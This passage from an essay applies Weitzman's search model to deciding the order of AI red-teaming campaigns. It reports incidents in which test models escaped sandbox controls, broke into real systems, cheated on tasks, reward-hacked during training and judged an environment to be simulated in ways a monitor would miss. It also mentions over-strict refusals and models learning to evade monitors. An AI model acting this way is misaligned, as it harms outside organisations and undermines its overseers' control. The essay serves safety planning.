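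Releasing a model to a small group of ordinary users is a kind of test that can harm those users. Suppose a trial with 5% of users exposes them to 5% of the prompt-injection loss and reveals the flaw half the time if it exists. The trial is worthwhile because its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.05 × 200 = 5, while it averts an expected 0.5 × 0.5 × 190 = 47.5 in later losses. The same calculation would be badly wrong for biology, because a single malicious user could cause the whole loss, and the 5% might include that person.

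### Earning something before the search ends

Staged release also lets a developer earn money while it is still testing, whereas Pandora collects nothing until she stops searching. Weitzman warned that interim rewards could make his rule fail in extreme cases, because it might be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that pays modestly while the search for something better continues.

Even a moderate effect can change the order of testing. In the earlier example of a model with either strict or light filters, testing the light version first had an expected value of 109, against 103 for testing the strict version first. Now suppose that a strict version that passes its test can go on sale while testers work on the light one, and earns 10 in that time. The strict version has a 0.9 chance of passing, so starting with it gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, which raises its expected value to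 112. Testing the strict version first becomes the better choice once the interim earnings exceed about 6.7.

Anthropic seems to have reasoned along these lines with Fable 5. It wanted to release the model quickly, so it accepted safeguards it considered stricter than ideal and planned to narrow them later. Users got most of the model's abilities months earlier than they might have otherwise, but they also got some needless refusals.

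### Why a fix calls for more testing

In Weitzman's problem, Pandora never has to check a box twice, but in red-teaming, a fix can force the developer to retest a category it thought was settled. For example, retraining a model to ignore instructions in web pages changes the same weights that determine how it answers questions about viruses.

A fix may also replace one kind of error with another, as Fable 5's new classifier did. The same trade-off can appear between models. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99%.

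*Regression testing* means repeating old tests after a change to check that earlier fixes still work. When OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against Astra, it found no material regressions. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploit on its benchmark. A search for new techniques found further jailbreaks, so OpenAI added protections and continued testing those. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the models that wrote the attacks.

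Replaying old attacks is much cheaper than running a new campaign, but it catches only some of the flaws. Suppose a fix for prompt injection has a 2% chance of reopening each of the other three categories. A full campaign finds any reopened flaw, while a replay costs 5 and finds it half the time. The table shows the value of the campaign and the replay after costs, leaving out monitoring.

| Category | Full campaign | Replay of old attacks |
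|---|---|---|
| Cyber | −20 | 5 |
| Sabotage | 20 | 35 |
| Biology | 300 | 195 |

The developer should repeat the whole biology campaign but only replay old attacks for cyber and sabotage. If it tested for sabotage and biology before fixing prompt injection, it may have to run the full biology campaign twice. This is a reason to put tests that often lead to retraining early in the sequence, even if the failures they look for would cause only small losses.

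Fixing a problem with a classifier outside the model is less likely to reopen other categories than retraining the model, because the classifier leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

### Harm before release

All these calculations assume that a model does no harm until the developer releases it, which is no longer a safe assumption. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude could get away with a "rogue deployment" there.

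Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for ways to cheat on their tasks were a primary cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

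Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reported three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In August, the company found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first scan had missed.

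In both companies' tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents in its first report. OpenAI later built a test in which the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor that could exceed 100. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release.

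The incidents also provide some evidence about how much of the sabotage loss monitoring would avert, which the example assumed to be 20%. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. If monitoring averted half of the sabotage loss, the benefit per unit of cost of testing for sabotage would fall from 2.7 to 1.7, below that of testing for cyber.

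Through these accidents, a campaign meant to measure cyber ability revealed a danger closer to sabotage, which planned tests had missed. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that recreate parts of the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of those runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

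### Accidents in the index

Weitzman's formula can include the risk of an accident. In a footnote, he allows for a chance that investigating a box causes a catastrophe that cancels all rewards and ends the search. Let b be the probability that no accident happens. A searcher who holds a sure prize z is indifferent about opening a box with two outcomes when

z = b × [pR + (1 − p)z] − c

If there is no accident, she ends up with R or keeps z. If there is one, she loses everything. Solving for z gives

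z = (bpR − c) ÷ (1 − b + bp)

With b = 1, this is the familiar R − c/p. A 1% chance of an accident has very different effects on the four categories:

| Category | Index without accidents | Index with a 1% chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 15,000 | 9,930 |
| Sabotage | 2,800 | 2,320 |
| Cyber | 800 | 760 |
| Prompt injection | 180 | 176 |

Biology's index falls by a third because its flaws are so rare. A searcher with an endless supply of biology boxes would have to open 50 on average to find a flaw, and in about a third of those searches an accident would come first. In prompt injection, she would usually find a flaw within two or three boxes.

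There is little evidence on whether a 1% chance of an accident per campaign is realistic. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had accidents, or about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate a campaign of 235 runs would have a 1% chance of one. But four of the six were runs of the same badly configured test, which suggests that accidents cluster in a few campaigns. The rate also comes from one company's cyber tests before it improved its controls, and nothing comparable exists for biology.

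In Weitzman's model, an accident ends the search and loses the earlier findings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept their findings and later resumed testing. On the other hand, the formula counts only the searcher's lost prize and leaves out damage to other people. If an accident causes damage D, the developer must add the expected damage, (1 − b) × D, to the cost of the test.

If a biology accident were as bad as the flaw itself, a loss of 20,000, a 1% chance of one would add 200 to the cost and reduce the index from 9,930 to about 3,220. If the developer could resume testing and keep all its results, the ordinary formula would apply with a cost of 300, giving an index of 5,000. In cyber, an accident as bad as the flaw would add only 10 to the cost and reduce the index from 760 to about 710.

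Safer test environments are therefore worth a lot of money. Even ignoring damage to others, the developer could spend twice as much on the biology campaign to eliminate the 1% risk and have about the same index as before. Many precautions should cost much less. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify before every cyber evaluation that the test environment is sealed off, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision first. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the run as it happens. Unlike refusals, isolating a model from the internet doesn't hide its abilities.

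An accident can also delay other campaigns. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, and OpenAI delayed its largest training runs. A developer should include such delays in D.

### Testing during training or testing the finished system

If a model can do harm before release, testing only the finished system is too late for some dangers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". OpenAI's experience supports this. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access, nearly two months before a security alert exposed the breach.

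Problems found early can also be easy to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing the assigned tasks properly. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training. If it had discovered this behavior only in the finished model, it would have had to undo much more work or try to train the behavior away.

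It is less clear whether outsiders should examine training runs too. The case for this in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* depends on whether scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, is much easier to detect during training than in the final version. The post argues that this is likely but very uncertain. Outside testers are also short of time, and some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. If they also had to test several unfinished versions, they could have too little time for the released one.

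Tests of the finished system cover its real safeguards, instructions and tools, which may not exist yet during training. Testing during training also risks teaching the model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the bad behaviour, if the developer uses the monitor's warnings to adjust rewards. Anthropic modified the monitor for its training environments to reduce this risk.

Leaving monitoring aside, the expected loss from sabotage is 200. Suppose that 40% of it, or 80, would occur during training and internal use. A campaign just before release can avert only the other 120. An early campaign can avert the 80 and whatever part of the 120 comes from flaws already present at that point, so it is better if such flaws account for more than a third of the later loss. If they account for half, the early campaign averts 140, and a second campaign before release would just break even, averting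 the remaining 60 at a cost of 60.

It makes sense to test for prompt injection late, because most of its harm occurs once agents work for outside users, and its safeguards are often among the last parts of the product to be built. Biology needs both early and late tests. The developer should measure the model's biological ability during training, because a capable model needs protection against theft as soon as it exists, but the public safeguards can be tested only once they are in place.
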